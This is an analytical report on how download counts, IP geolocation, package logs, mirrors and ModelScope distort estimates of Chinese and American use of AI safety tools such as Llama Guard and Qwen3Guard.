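2,400,000 / 500,000 = 4.8.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 2.7 million downloads after 30 days, only slightly more, but its ratio is 13.1 because large models usually get far fewer downloads. The ratio is clearly better than raw download counts for comparing a small model with a large one.

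Dividing one download count by another doesn't remove automated pulls, because both the numerator and the denominator include them. They cancel out only if they make up the same share of both. A model that vLLM uses in its tests would still score too high compared with models that vLLM doesn't test with.

Guard models also need a different comparison group. A 4-billion-parameter guard model with 20,000 downloads after 30 days would score 0.04 against the same 500,000, even if no other guard model had ever done so well. The low score would mostly reflect how many more people want a chatbot than a filter. Ranking guard models only against each other would avoid this, but there may not be ten of similar size with a long enough record. Llama Guard 4, for example, has 12 billion parameters and isn't in the same size class as any version of Qwen3Guard.

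Lambert and Brand designed their study to follow prominent models that generate text, not safety tools. They leave out other kinds of model because small classifiers can dominate download figures while having little effect on technical progress. This excludes Prompt Guard, which only classifies. Llama Guard and the generative Qwen3Guard write their labels as text, but a list of prominent general models is still the wrong basis for judging them. The study also leaves out test datasets and evaluation libraries, which aren't models.

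### Whether other measures agree

Despite these problems, both teams defend downloads as evidence. Longpre and colleagues consider filtered downloads by far the most reliable measure of how widely people adopt open models. In the later version of their paper, they are more cautious and treat downloads as a sign of relative attention and reuse, not of deployment. Lambert and Brand accept that automated systems inflate the counts, but find that the other available measures show the same trends.

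One of these measures is the number of new derivative models, which developers make by adapting existing ones. Another is token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models running on other companies' servers. Token counts reflect actual use more closely than downloads do. By early 2026, Chinese models led on all three measures, with 70% of new derivatives in February and 72.7% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in January.

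This agreement is evidence because test pipelines could inflate Qwen's downloads, but they wouldn't lead people to send more text to Chinese models through OpenRouter. However, OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures only for the ten most-used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues also considered using OpenRouter data but decided against it, because OpenRouter has a limited set of users and favours models that aren't available through other services.

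The measures match less closely for individual developers. Qwen had 87.5 million downloads in December 2025, more than DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI and five other developers combined. Yet DeepSeek led on OpenRouter in January with 31.1% of the tokens. Xiaomi came second with 27.2% because of MiMo-V2-Flash, a large model it had released only in December. Lambert and Brand found no comparable rise in the model's downloads.

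This is probably because a hosting company can download a model once and then run it for thousands of customers. The same could happen with a guard model on a cloud provider's servers.

The agreement therefore supports broad conclusions about how the large model families rank, such as Qwen's rise and Llama's decline, but not their exact order. It gives little support to a ranking of guard models, which Lambert and Brand didn't test.

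It also gives no evidence about who the users are, because Lambert and Brand sort all three measures by the country of the model's maker.

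## Finding the user's country

Press reports of national download shares count downloads by the country of the model's maker. Hugging Face's public counters don't show the downloaders' countries, so the user's country has to come from other records, most of which depend on IP addresses.

### Why the published shares disagree

Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1% of downloads to Chinese models and 15.8% to American ones, for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Hugging Face's spring 2026 post puts the Chinese models' share at 41%. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European ones, which makes the Chinese models' share 56%.

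A fourth figure comes from the same project as the first. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from Longpre and colleagues' online dashboard in which China has 44.2% and the United States 27.9%.

| Figure | Models | Downloads | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longpre and colleagues, paper | All kinds, created August 2024 to August 2025 | At most one per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
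| Longpre and colleagues, dashboard | All kinds, in their first year | Public counts for 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face, spring post | Not explained | Not explained, "past year" | 41% | Not given in the text |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 prominent language models | All requests since November 2023, with some spikes removed | 56% | 35% |

Much of the disagreement comes from models that aren't assigned to a country. Longpre and colleagues attribute 33.8% of downloads to models published by individuals and another 23.8% to models from groups that are international or exist only online. They looked up each organisation's headquarters by hand but didn't locate individuals, to protect their privacy, so a model that a student in Beijing publishes under her own name adds nothing to China's share. Lambert and Brand have no such categories, because they follow prominent models and assign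 every maker to the United States, China or Europe.

Without the downloads that have no country, only 42.4% of the paper's total remains. China's share of that is

17.1 / 42.4 = 40.3%,

and the American share is 37.3%. The Chinese figure is close to Hugging Face's 41%, but the post doesn't explain its calculation, so this may be a coincidence.

A country's share also depends on how repackaged models are counted. LM Studio's community account, which converts other developers' models for use on personal computers, has 16.4% of the paper's downloads for the year. These downloads count for LM Studio, even when Alibaba or Meta trained the model. If half of them were of Chinese models, crediting the original makers would raise China's share from 17.1% to 25.3%. Longpre and colleagues credit the original makers in some of their other charts. According to the later version of their paper, they do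 so by following each model's listed parents back to the first ancestor, using the first parent on the list if there are several.

According to the paper, the dashboard's results differ slightly from its own because the dashboard uses public counts, but for China the difference is 27 points. The table in The Decoder implies about 6.1 billion downloads, while the paper reports 2.2 billion over five years, so repeated requests must make up much of the gap. Individuals and online groups also have much smaller shares in the dashboard's table, which suggests that the dashboard may credit repackaged models to their original makers.

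Even the headquarters rule, which Lambert and Brand call an imperfect proxy, leaves room for judgement. They classify Hugging Face's own models as European, although the company has its headquarters in New York.

The ratio of Chinese to American downloads varies less than the Chinese share does. It is 1.08 in the paper, 1.58 in the dashboard's table and 1.59 in Lambert and Brand's count. China leads in all three, but a Chinese share of downloads means little without a list of the models counted.

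Company download totals are also grouped by maker. Fortune (2026) cites Hugging Face's August report that Google had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta had 227 million.

### How Chinese models became Chinese downloads

Several outlets have repeated Hugging Face's ambiguous wording about monthly downloads. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, copies it almost word for word, and Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026) reports that China has overtaken the United States in monthly downloads. Both add that the 41% refers to Chinese models, so a careful reader can still work out the meaning.

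SuanNi's *Why China Overtook the US on Hugging Face* calls China the world's largest monthly downloader of open models. This is a claim about users that nothing in Hugging Face's post supports. The same article later correctly gives the 41% as Chinese models' share of downloads. The Decoder writes that over 44% of downloads "now come from China", above a table whose caption refers to the models' origin. OODA Loop's *China leapfrogs US in global market for 'open' AI models* avoids the problem by describing downloads of new "Chinese-made open models".

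The mistake matters more for safety tools than for a general account of the AI race, because cross-border use depends on both the developer's country and the user's. Suppose that all downloads of guard models in one month come from China or the United States, with 6,000 downloads of Chinese guard models and 4,000 of American ones. Users in China could account for anywhere from none to all of the 4,000 downloads of American models.

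Now suppose Hugging Face also announced that Chinese users had made 3,000 of the 10,000 downloads. That still leaves a wide range:

| | Least Chinese use of American models | Most Chinese use of American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese users, Chinese models | 3,000 | 0 |
| Chinese users, American models | 0 | 3,000 |
| American users, Chinese models | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| American users, American models | 4,000 | 1,000 |

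Both columns are consistent with every total, but Chinese developers use no American guard models in one and only American guard models in the other. Telling these cases apart requires a breakdown by country for each tool, or at least for each maker's tools.

### Hugging Face's chart of regional use

The closest public equivalent to such a breakdown is a chart in Hugging Face's spring post, which accompanies its statement that models and datasets are used most in their home regions. The post suggests that developers choose models that suit their languages and technical needs. That could apply to guard models too, since a filter that works well in English may miss insults in Korean.

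The statement can mean several things, because the post's text doesn't define "used" or give a period. Suppose Korean models get 1,000 downloads, of which 300 come from South Korea, 250 from the United States and the rest from many other countries. South Korea then downloads its own models more than any other country does, but 70% of the downloads come from abroad. Or suppose only 100 of the downloads come from South Korea, while Korean users make 2% of all downloads on the site. Their share of Korean model downloads would then be 10%, five times their share of all downloads, but Americans would still download more Korean models than they do.

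Outsiders can't reconstruct the chart either. Hugging Face credits it to its own data, but the post doesn't link to a dataset for it. Several other charts in the post come from Longpre and colleagues, whose released figures include the country of the organisation that made each model but nothing about the people who downloaded it. The Hugging Face chart is evidence that the company can sort use by region in some way, but nobody can use it to find how many Chinese developers downloaded Llama Guard.

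### Where an IP address points

Websites usually estimate a visitor's country by looking up the IP address in a commercial database. This tends to work for someone at home or in an office. It works less well for software developers, who often use rented servers and VPNs, which pass their traffic through a computer elsewhere.

| Who downloads the tool | Country of the IP address | Headquarters of the organisation |
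| --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer at a Shanghai company, using a VPN with an exit in Los Angeles | United States | China |
| A San Francisco start-up with rented servers in Singapore | Singapore | United States |
| A researcher in Alibaba's California office | United States | China |
| A researcher in Microsoft's Beijing laboratory | China | United States |

In the first two cases the address gives the wrong location. In the other two it correctly shows where the researcher is, but the claim may be about something else. The researcher at Alibaba should count as Chinese if the question is whether Chinese companies rely on American filters, while the researcher at Microsoft should be counted if it is which safety tools people in China can get.

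A country breakdown of Hugging Face's logs would understate Chinese use, probably by a lot. China blocks Hugging Face, so a developer there needs a VPN or something similar to reach it directly, and then appears to be in another country. American developers have little reason to appear to be in China, so errors in the other direction don't cancel this out.

VPNs also distort user counts. If 200 engineers in China reach Hugging Face from the same VPN IP address in Los Angeles without logging in, a rule that identifies users by IP address would count them as one user in the United States.

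Rented servers mostly shift recorded downloads towards countries with many data centres. Companies choose a cloud region for its price, speed or available chips, and Chinese companies also rent capacity in Southeast Asia. A single company can have a large effect on the counts. If Lab A, which makes 1,920 requests a month for its guard model, rented its machines in Virginia, all of those requests would count as American wherever its staff were.

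### Country codes in the Python package logs

The best public source of users' countries covers code libraries. The Python Package Index (PyPI) publishes a log with one line for every file that someone downloads from it. Each line gives the time, the package and version, the program that made the request and a two-letter country code based on the IP address. The log is free to search, within limits, through Google's BigQuery service. This query would give garak's downloads by country for September 2026:

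```
SELECT country_code, details.ci, COUNT(*) AS downloads
FROM `bigquery-public-data.pypi.file_downloads`
WHERE file.project = 'garak'
  AND DATE(timestamp) BETWEEN '2026-09-01' AND '2026-09-30'
GROUP BY 1, 2
```

The field `details.ci` is "true" when the installer detects that it is running in a continuous-integration system. Outsiders can use this field to exclude some automated downloads, which they can't do with Hugging Face's public counts. An empty field doesn't prove that a person was involved, since the installer detects only systems that identify themselves in certain ways.

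Here is an imaginary month for garak, with round numbers to show how the calculation works:

| Country code | Downloads | Marked as automated tests | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 60,000 | 45,000 | 15,000 |
| Singapore | 6,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| China | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All others | 32,800 | 12,800 | 20,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

China accounts for 1.2% of all downloads, and 2.5% when downloads marked as tests are excluded. Its share doubles because the tests run mostly in American data centres. These would include tests for Chinese projects on GitHub, because GitHub's test machines run in Microsoft's cloud.

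The next step is to allow for misplaced addresses. Let N be the number of remaining downloads, C the number with a Chinese code and T the number that Chinese users really made. Let a be the share of Chinese users' downloads that get a Chinese code, and b the share of everyone else's downloads that do. Then

C = a × T + b × (N − T),

and so

T = (C − b × N) / (a − b).

If no one else's downloads are coded as Chinese, b is zero and T is 1,000 divided by a. If 90% of Chinese users' downloads are coded correctly, T is about 1,100. If only 25% are, T is 4,000, or 10% of the remaining downloads, and most of the 3,000 missing downloads could be among those coded as Singapore.

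Small errors in the other direction matter too, because there are so many more downloads from outside China. Suppose half of Chinese users' downloads get the right code. With b at zero, T is 2,000. If just 1% of everyone else's downloads get a Chinese code, for example because they come from foreign companies' offices in China, then

T = (1,000 − 400) / (0.5 − 0.01) ≈ 1,220.

Allowing for an error rate of 1% lowers the estimate by almost two fifths. It would be sensible to report such a result as a range, with the assumed values of a and b beside it.

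The log has other gaps. Python's standard installer keeps a copy of the packages it downloads, and reinstalling from that copy doesn't add a line to the log. The log also omits people who install OpenCompass directly from GitHub or use a Chinese mirror of PyPI. It does count an installation when another package installs garak as a component, even if the user has never heard of garak.

The main limit of PyPI data is that PyPI distributes code. The data can help locate users of garak, NNsight and OpenCompass, but Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are sets of weights that people usually run with general libraries such as transformers. A download of transformers from China doesn't show which model the user loaded.

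### GitHub's Innovation Graph

GitHub publishes quarterly figures for each country or economy in a dataset called the Innovation Graph. These include the number of developers, the number of pushes (uploads of code), and the number of developers who work on repositories with a particular topic label. The dataset also counts the pushes and pull requests (proposed changes) between each pair of economies. GitHub infers locations from IP addresses and leaves out figures based on fewer than 100 developers.

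The Innovation Graph's data on pairs of economies could show whether American and Chinese developers are working together more or less than a year ago, but not whether any of that work involved garak or OpenCompass, because the data don't include repository names. Topic labels are only a partial substitute, because repository owners choose them and many choose none.

The dataset also records work on code rather than its use, so a bank that runs garak every night without changing it adds nothing to the data. The Innovation Graph is useful mainly as background for comparison. For example, if Chinese developers made up 10% of GitHub's active developers but 1% of a tool's apparent users, either the tool would be unusually rare in China or its Chinese users would be unusually hard to identify.

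### Access forms

Some publishers let people download a model only after they accept conditions or fill in a form. Longpre and colleagues call such models gated, and find that they account for about 3.6% of 2025 downloads among the popular models examined by hand. Often the user only has to share a username and email address, but publishers can ask for more. On the form for its Llama models, including recent versions of Llama Guard, Meta asks for the applicant's name, date of birth, country and affiliation.

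An affiliation is better evidence of a user's country than an IP address. If the engineer in Shanghai enters her employer's name, the form identifies her as a Chinese user even though her VPN gives her a Los Angeles IP address. Users also have to log in to download a gated model, which makes repeated downloads by one account easier to recognise.

The answers may be false. A publisher can refuse a request, so an applicant who expects to be refused because of her country has a reason to enter another one. One form can also cover a whole family of models, in which case Meta may not know whether the applicant wanted the guard model or the chatbot. Finally, a form records only that someone asked for access, so Lab B, where one engineer downloads a guard model for 500 colleagues, would appear as one applicant, as would a student who never downloads the files.

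Only a model's publisher sees the answers on its access form. Meta could count the Chinese applicants for Llama Guard and publish the total without naming anyone. Alibaba couldn't do the same for American users of Qwen3Guard, the main Chinese guard model, because anyone can download it without filling in a form.

### Accounts with a known location

Another approach is to start with accounts whose country is known and look at what they publish. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) describes a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea of 1,845 models that accounts in South Korea published on Hugging Face from January to August 2026. Of these, 49.3% built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones. Alibaba's Qwen was the basis for 864, and models from all other Chinese makers were the basis for about 46.

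A claim about cross-border use needs this kind of figure, which groups the users in one country by the makers they rely on. But Ma doesn't explain how the think tank decided that an account was South Korean, and accounts that give no location are easy to miss. The three shares also add up to about 100%, so the study seems to have left out models built on anything else, such as those of France's Mistral.

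The same method could find Chinese accounts that publish adapted versions of Llama Guard. It would miss companies that keep their adapted versions private and companies that use the model unchanged, as most users of a filter probably do.

### What Hugging Face could release

Hugging Face could answer much of the question with one table. The table could give the number of distinct users in each country and the number of downloads for each safety tool and month, counting at most one download per user per day. Hugging Face already gives some paying publishers country information about their own models, so it wouldn't have to collect anything new.

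Hugging Face has released similar data before. It shared internal data with Longpre and colleagues, and gave Lambert and Brand download histories that weren't public. Its monthly figures on coding agents include shares as small as 0.08%, for Replit in June 2026.

To protect privacy, Hugging Face would need to set a minimum cell size, the number of users below which it hides a country's figure. Suppose the minimum is 10 and a guard model has 800 users in the United States, 240 in India, 90 in Germany and 6 in China. Hugging Face would hide the figure for China, but if the table also gives the total of 1,136, anyone could subtract the other three figures and get 6. To prevent this, Hugging Face would have to hide a second country's figure, round the total or combine small countries into one group.

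A minimum would hide much of the use that matters here, since cross-border use of a specialised tool may involve only a few organisations. This could happen even with a popular tool such as Qwen3Guard, whose six models have separate pages. If each page had eight American users in a month, too few to meet the minimum, all six American figures would be blank. The total could be anywhere from 8 American users, if the same people used every model, to 48, if nobody used more than one. Counting distinct users across all six pages, or over three months instead of one, would bring many of these figures above the minimum.

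Hugging Face could also make the figures less misleading by counting requests from known data centres and VPN services separately. Suppose a guard model had 500 users with American addresses, 350 of them at data centres or VPN services. Only the other 150 addresses would be a useful guide to where the user is. The separate count would show how large the error might be, though not how many of the 350 users were Chinese.

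The table would still omit people who get the tool through a mirror or a private copy. It also would not show what the other users do with the tool, though the number of days each of them returned would be a hint.

### Who holds the logs

PyPI's logs are public, and GitHub's belong to Microsoft. Hugging Face owns the full logs for the models and datasets it hosts. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The deal still needs regulatory approval, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

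Nvidia makes its own safety tools, including garak and the Nemotron guard models. After the purchase, it would control the records of who downloads Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which compete with Nvidia's own guard models. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) describes Nvidia's promises to keep the site open and neutral between suppliers and to let developers choose their hardware, cloud provider and software. Those promises concern access to the platform and wouldn't oblige Nvidia to share download data with researchers.

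The sale could also change how Chinese users reach the site. TechRadar quotes a warning in Nvidia's filing to the American securities regulator that government restrictions may harm the Hugging Face platform. If new restrictions pushed more Chinese developers onto VPNs or other platforms, China's share in any breakdown by country would fall even if those developers kept using the same tools. A table that began before the deal closes would at least give researchers a baseline for spotting this change.

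## Counting use that passes through mirrors, ModelScope and private copies

Even a full table of Hugging Face users by country would cover only requests that reach Hugging Face. Chinese developers have an extra reason to get their tools elsewhere, because their government blocks the site. In the equation for D, the block lowers v_c, the share of a country's requests that reaches the counter. The size of the drop depends on how each developer gets around the block.

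### Access to Hugging Face from China

Rest of World (2024) dates the start of the block to 7 May 2023, using data from GFWeb, a system that researchers at several North American universities built to test which websites China's national firewall blocks. *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that users complained on Hugging Face's forum that month about poor connections. The newsletter ChinaTalk described the site as fully unavailable since at least 12 September, so the block may have been patchy over the summer. In October, a Hugging Face spokesperson confirmed the problem and attributed it to government regulations. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, by L-Squared for ChinaTalk, says that people in China needed a VPN to reach the site by then.

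Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023, seven months after the block began, so its Chinese downloads can't be compared with an earlier period of normal access.

The evidence for the last two years is thinner. The documentation of pyVideoTrans, a program for translating videos, says that users in mainland China can't reach Hugging Face directly. In the forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, which was online by March 2026, one person replied that the main site was still blocked and that hf.space, where people try models in a browser, had become unreachable on many networks. That person relied on users' reports for the claim about hf.space and knew of no formal measurement. Voidly's tracking page, *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?*, has paused its live checks and doesn't say whether the site is blocked. Most people in China probably still can't reach the site directly,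 but these sources don't show how many requests get through.

China treats GitHub more leniently than Hugging Face. Matsakis notes that the government has blocked GitHub at times but leaves it partly accessible, probably because so many Chinese software engineers depend on it. A developer in Shanghai may be able to download garak's code directly from GitHub but still need another way to get Llama Guard.

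### A request through hf-mirror.com

One such route is HF-Mirror (hf-mirror.com), which describes itself on its homepage as a non-profit project that helps developers in China download models and datasets quickly. The page lists padeoe as the operator and advertises a partner that rents out computing power.

To use the mirror, a developer adds one line that sets HF_ENDPOINT, a variable that holds the address from which Hugging Face's Python library fetches files. The code that loads the guard model stays the same, but the library now requests config.json from hf-mirror.com instead of huggingface.co.

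Some developers use hf-mirror.com without having chosen it, because pyVideoTrans connects to it by default. Other software makes it easy to choose. *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, a page in the documentation for the Python library MindNLP, gives the setting for it. In September 2025, qxo (2025) added support for HF_ENDPOINT to LocalAI, a program for running models on one's own machines, and used the same mirror as the example.

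Whether Hugging Face counts a download depends on what the mirror does with the request for config.json:

| What the mirror does | Does Hugging Face count a download? | Address that Hugging Face sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redirects the user's program to Hugging Face | Yes | The user's, or that of the user's VPN |
| Relays the request and passes back the answer | Yes | The mirror's |
| Sends a stored copy after checking with Hugging Face for a newer one | Yes, because a HEAD request counts | The mirror's |
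| Sends a stored copy without checking | No | None |

A redirect works only if the user can reach the address it points to, so redirecting someone in China to huggingface.co would fail without a VPN.

HF-Mirror's homepage documents the settings for users but not what the server does with their requests. padeoe's blog post *huggingface-hub的几个bug的解决方案记录*, about bugs that affected the mirror's users, gives some clues. padeoe reports that people could upload a folder to their Hugging Face account through the mirror, which is possible only if the mirror passes the upload on. A different upload command failed because the library received a reply containing an unexpected huggingface.co address. The mirror seems to have relayed Hugging Face's own reply unchanged.

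These clues are old, since the ID of one failed request in the post encodes the date 11 March 2024. They also concern uploads, and the mirror could relay uploads while serving popular files from stored copies. The claim that Hugging Face counts downloads through hf-mirror.com is therefore only an inference.

A publisher could test this by uploading a new model that nobody else uses, fetching its config.json through the mirror 100 times and watching the download counter. If the count rises by about 100, the mirror relays each request or checks with Hugging Face each time, whereas a rise of one or two means it answers most requests from its own copy. How the mirror handles the much larger weight files affects the count for GGUF copies, where the weights are the counted file, but not for Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard.

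### Many users behind one address

If the mirror relays requests to Hugging Face, the download count on a model's page stays complete, but the recorded location is probably wrong. The relay has to reach Hugging Face, so it probably connects from outside mainland China. Downloads by its Chinese users would then appear under the country it connects from.

Datasets could also lose downloads, because Hugging Face merges requests from one IP address within five minutes. If the mirror has a single outgoing address, its users can add at most

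12 × 24 × 30 = 8,640 downloads

to a dataset in a 30-day month. Few safety datasets would come near that limit, but a popular one could lose some downloads at busy times.

Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, and this rule could have a much larger effect. If Hugging Face uses IP addresses to identify people who haven't logged in, everyone behind the mirror's address counts as one user and adds at most 30 downloads a month to any model's total. The rule is the best available correction for repeated requests, but it would then remove nearly all the Chinese use that comes through the mirror from the count.

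This would lower Llama Guard's download count less than Qwen3Guard's. HF-Mirror doesn't support logins, so anyone who wants a gated model such as Llama Guard has to log in on Hugging Face's site, apply for access and copy an access token, a code that identifies the account. HF-Mirror provides commands that send this token with the download request. If the mirror passes the token on, Hugging Face can tell Llama Guard users apart even though they share an address. Qwen3Guard needs no token. In data that count one download per user per day, Chinese developers could therefore seem to prefer the American model only because Hugging Face can identify its users.

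The operator of hf-mirror.com, padeoe, can count the people who use the mirror better than Hugging Face can, because the mirror's server receives each request directly, with the address of the user or the user's network. A monthly total from padeoe for each guard model would be valuable evidence, even without information about individuals.

### Guard models on ModelScope

Developers in China can use ModelScope, Alibaba's platform, instead of Hugging Face. Dragonfly's *P2P accelerated AI model downloads* (2026) describes ModelScope as particularly strong in Chinese language models. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard on both platforms. Another Chinese developer also released a more recent family of guard models on both, as inclusionAI's *SingGuard-8b-GGUF* shows.

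Chinese tutorials also send people to ModelScope. *复现 Qwen3Guard 实时安全,逐词响应* shows how to run Qwen3Guard on a machine rented from a Chinese provider, using the 4-billion-parameter version from ModelScope. Readers who follow the guide add nothing to Alibaba's download count on Hugging Face.

ModelScope also has American guard models. Llama Guard 3 is there under an account called LLM-Research, not under Meta's name. Proginn's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* (2024), a listing on a Chinese site for freelance programmers, linked to this copy on 31 July 2024, the same month Meta released the model. Meta's licence lets others distribute the model if they include the agreement and the "Built with Llama" notice, so a re-upload like this can be legitimate without any action by Meta.

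*Llama-Guard-3-8B NPU 适配验证*, posted by ggg_0963 on the Chinese code platform GitCode, describes downloading this copy of Llama Guard 3 from ModelScope and running it on an Ascend 910B2, a Huawei AI chip. The program loads the model from a local folder. Neither the download nor the later runs would have added to the count on Hugging Face, and the download command contains no token from Meta's access form.

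ggg_0963 tested only whether Llama Guard runs properly on the chip. In four short trials, ggg_0963 asked the model to name the capital of France, write some code, translate a sentence and do a sum. In a longer test on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model answered 23.98% correctly, compared with 24.60% on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of these questions have four options, so both scores are about what guessing would produce. None of the reported tests involved classifying a harmful message. This is good evidence that somebody tried an American safety tool on Chinese hardware, but not that anyone deployed it to filter messages.

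ModelScope probably matters more for Llama Guard than for models that don't require an access form. A Chinese developer who downloads Llama Guard through hf-mirror.com still has to reach Hugging Face once to apply for access. Downloading it from ModelScope avoids both the block on Hugging Face and the form.

### Why the two counts don't add up

Adding a tool's ModelScope downloads to its Hugging Face downloads does not give a world total, nor does dividing one by the other give the Chinese share, even for a model that its maker publishes on both platforms.

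Download counts from Hugging Face and ModelScope may cover different periods. PromptLayer's page *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B*, about the smallest generative Qwen3Guard model, listed 3.1 million Hugging Face downloads in June 2026. PromptLayer describes this as the total since release, but the field that Hugging Face's API returns by default covers only 30 days. The model averaged about 11,000 downloads a day over nine months if the figure is a total, or about 103,000 a day over 30 days if PromptLayer used the default field. This uncertainty alone could make a ratio of ModelScope to Hugging Face downloads wrong by a factor of about nine.

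Suppose a guard model shows 30,000 downloads on Hugging Face for the past month and 60,000 on ModelScope since its release a year ago. ModelScope's monthly average is 5,000, a sixth of the Hugging Face figure, even though its displayed total is twice as large.

The counting rules matter just as much. Hugging Face counts a HEAD request for config.json as a full download. A platform that counts only completed transfers would record far fewer downloads for the same user activity, and one that counts every file would record 15 downloads when somebody fetches a folder of 15 files. Comparing counts from two platforms therefore requires a written record of the rule each one used on the dates in question.

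Some users also appear on both platforms. If 40 teams fetch a tool from Hugging Face, 30 fetch it from ModelScope and 20 of them do both, the tool has

40 + 30 − 20 = 50 users.

Adding the two groups gives 70. Nobody outside the two companies can measure the overlap, and the companies themselves would have to match their account records to do it.

Not all of ModelScope's users are in China. A Chinese company's office in Singapore may use it because the company's software already downloads from it, and someone elsewhere may use it to avoid filling in Meta's access form.

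Comparing two guard models within ModelScope is more useful. If Llama Guard 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard have counts there for the same period, the counting rule is the same and the block on Hugging Face affects neither download. Most of the users are probably in China. Automated pulls and other copies of the two models on the platform could still distort the result, but this is the closest a public counter comes to comparing Chinese use of an American guard model and a Chinese one.

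### Re-uploads on Hugging Face

Re-uploads also split a model's download count within Hugging Face. tensorblock's *Llama-Guard-3-8B-GGUF*, a set of compressed copies for personal computers, showed 38 downloads in the last month on a page saved in April 2025. taozi555's *Llama-Guard-3-8B-FP8*, a copy in another compressed format, showed one in November 2024. People also re-upload Chinese guard models. By August 2026, the largest generative Qwen3Guard also had a page under Tonycoder11's account, *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*.

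These copies get too little use to change a total much, but missing them can distort a claim about who uses a tool. If a Chinese company puts its own copy of Llama Guard on Hugging Face and its 30 engineers use that copy, their downloads aren't counted on Meta's page and none of them fill in Meta's form.

### Code, packages and company servers

PyPI download counts for evaluation libraries have similar gaps. The public log omits installations from Chinese mirrors, such as the one at Tsinghua University, which many developers in China use because it is faster.

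The same people may be missing from several counts at once. *Huggingface镜像站的使用方法* (mylofty, 2024) gives the settings for Tsinghua's PyPI mirror and for hf-mirror.com. Someone who uses both doesn't appear in PyPI's log and may appear on Hugging Face only under the mirror's address. A low Chinese figure for garak therefore doesn't confirm a low one for Llama Guard, since using mirrors could have lowered both.

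Developers can also import a GitHub repository into Gitee or GitLink, two Chinese code platforms, and work from that copy without adding to GitHub's counts. OpenI, a platform connected with Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, had a copy of Meta's code for its safety tools by May 2024. The copy included the instructions in Meta's *Llama Guard*, which direct users to Meta's website to accept the licence. Meta then emails them a download link that expires after 24 hours. Downloads through this link bypass Hugging Face, whatever country the user is in.

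Xget combines several of these routes by relaying requests to GitHub, Hugging Face, the Python Package Index and many other sources. Its developers encourage people to run their own instance. If 100 companies each run a private instance, their requests come from 100 addresses that no list of known mirrors would contain.

Many large companies also run their own server between their staff and outside platforms, to control which software comes in and to avoid downloading the same file repeatedly. JFrog, which makes the widely used server Artifactory, tells its customers to set HF_ENDPOINT to their Artifactory address, just as users of hf-mirror.com set it to the mirror's. vtuber-plan's *Olah* is a free program for the same purpose. It stores each file the first time someone requests it, sends later users the stored copy, and lets an administrator decide which repositories staff may use.

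Dragonfly lets a company's machines pass pieces of a model to each other instead of each downloading the whole model from outside. It can download from Hugging Face or ModelScope, depending on the model address the user gives. A company could therefore change which platform counts its downloads by editing one line.

These servers hide American users as well as Chinese ones. An American bank with strict rules about outside software is likely to use Artifactory, and its engineers would be as hard to see as those at Lab B.

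### Use without a download

A company can also use a guard model on someone else's computers. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* offers Llama Guard 3 at $0.484 per million input tokens. Suppose a chatbot company sends it a million messages of 250 tokens each. That makes 250 million tokens and costs

250 × $0.484 = $121,

plus a small charge for the labels. The company has filtered a million messages and downloaded nothing. Microsoft's cloud catalogue also has Llama Guard 3, under Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*.

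The Chinese model, Qwen3Guard, has its own hosts. Featherless' *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* (2025) offers the largest generative version as a hosted service. In its release post, Qwen also directs companies to a guardrail service on Alibaba Cloud that runs on Qwen3Guard. This service may be the easiest way for a bank in Shanghai to use the model, and only Alibaba can count that use, which is among those that matter most for a claim about deployment.

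### Fifty users and their downloads

Take 50 developers in China, each at a different organisation, who use the same guard model. Each works with it on 20 days in a month and loads it five times on each of those days, with one request for config.json per load. Together they make

50 × 20 × 5 = 5,000 requests.

Someone in the group uses the model every day of the month. The figures below assume that Hugging Face identifies users by IP address.

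| Route | Hugging Face downloads | With one download per user per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VPN, with a separate address for each developer | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Mirror with one address that relays every request | 5,000 | 30 |
| Mirror with one address that keeps a copy and checks for a newer one ten times a day | 300 | 30 |
| ModelScope, or a copy from a colleague | 0 | 0 |

If a mirror checks ten times a day, the count over 30 days would be 300 whether the mirror serves 50 developers or 5,000. The count depends on how often the mirror checks, so it can't show how many people use the model.

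None of the four routes makes the developers visible as Chinese users.

### The direction of the error

Some errors could make Chinese use look larger than it is. A mirror that checked for a new config.json every minute would add 43,200 downloads in a month even if nobody used the model. Unstable connections can also make a program repeat a request.

However, most ways around the block lower the visible count. Requests to ModelScope, stored copies and private servers never reach Hugging Face, and VPNs and relays move Chinese requests into other countries' totals. Public counters therefore probably understate Chinese use of safety tools. No fixed multiplier can correct this, because the count for the same 50 people in the example above ranges from 5,000 to zero.

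Lambert and Brand also name ModelScope, local copies and cloud services as gaps in Hugging Face's data, but they expect the broad trends and the models' relative positions to hold anyway. That is reasonable for their question of how popular each maker's models are. It isn't reasonable for comparing use between countries, because the block affects users in China far more than users elsewhere.

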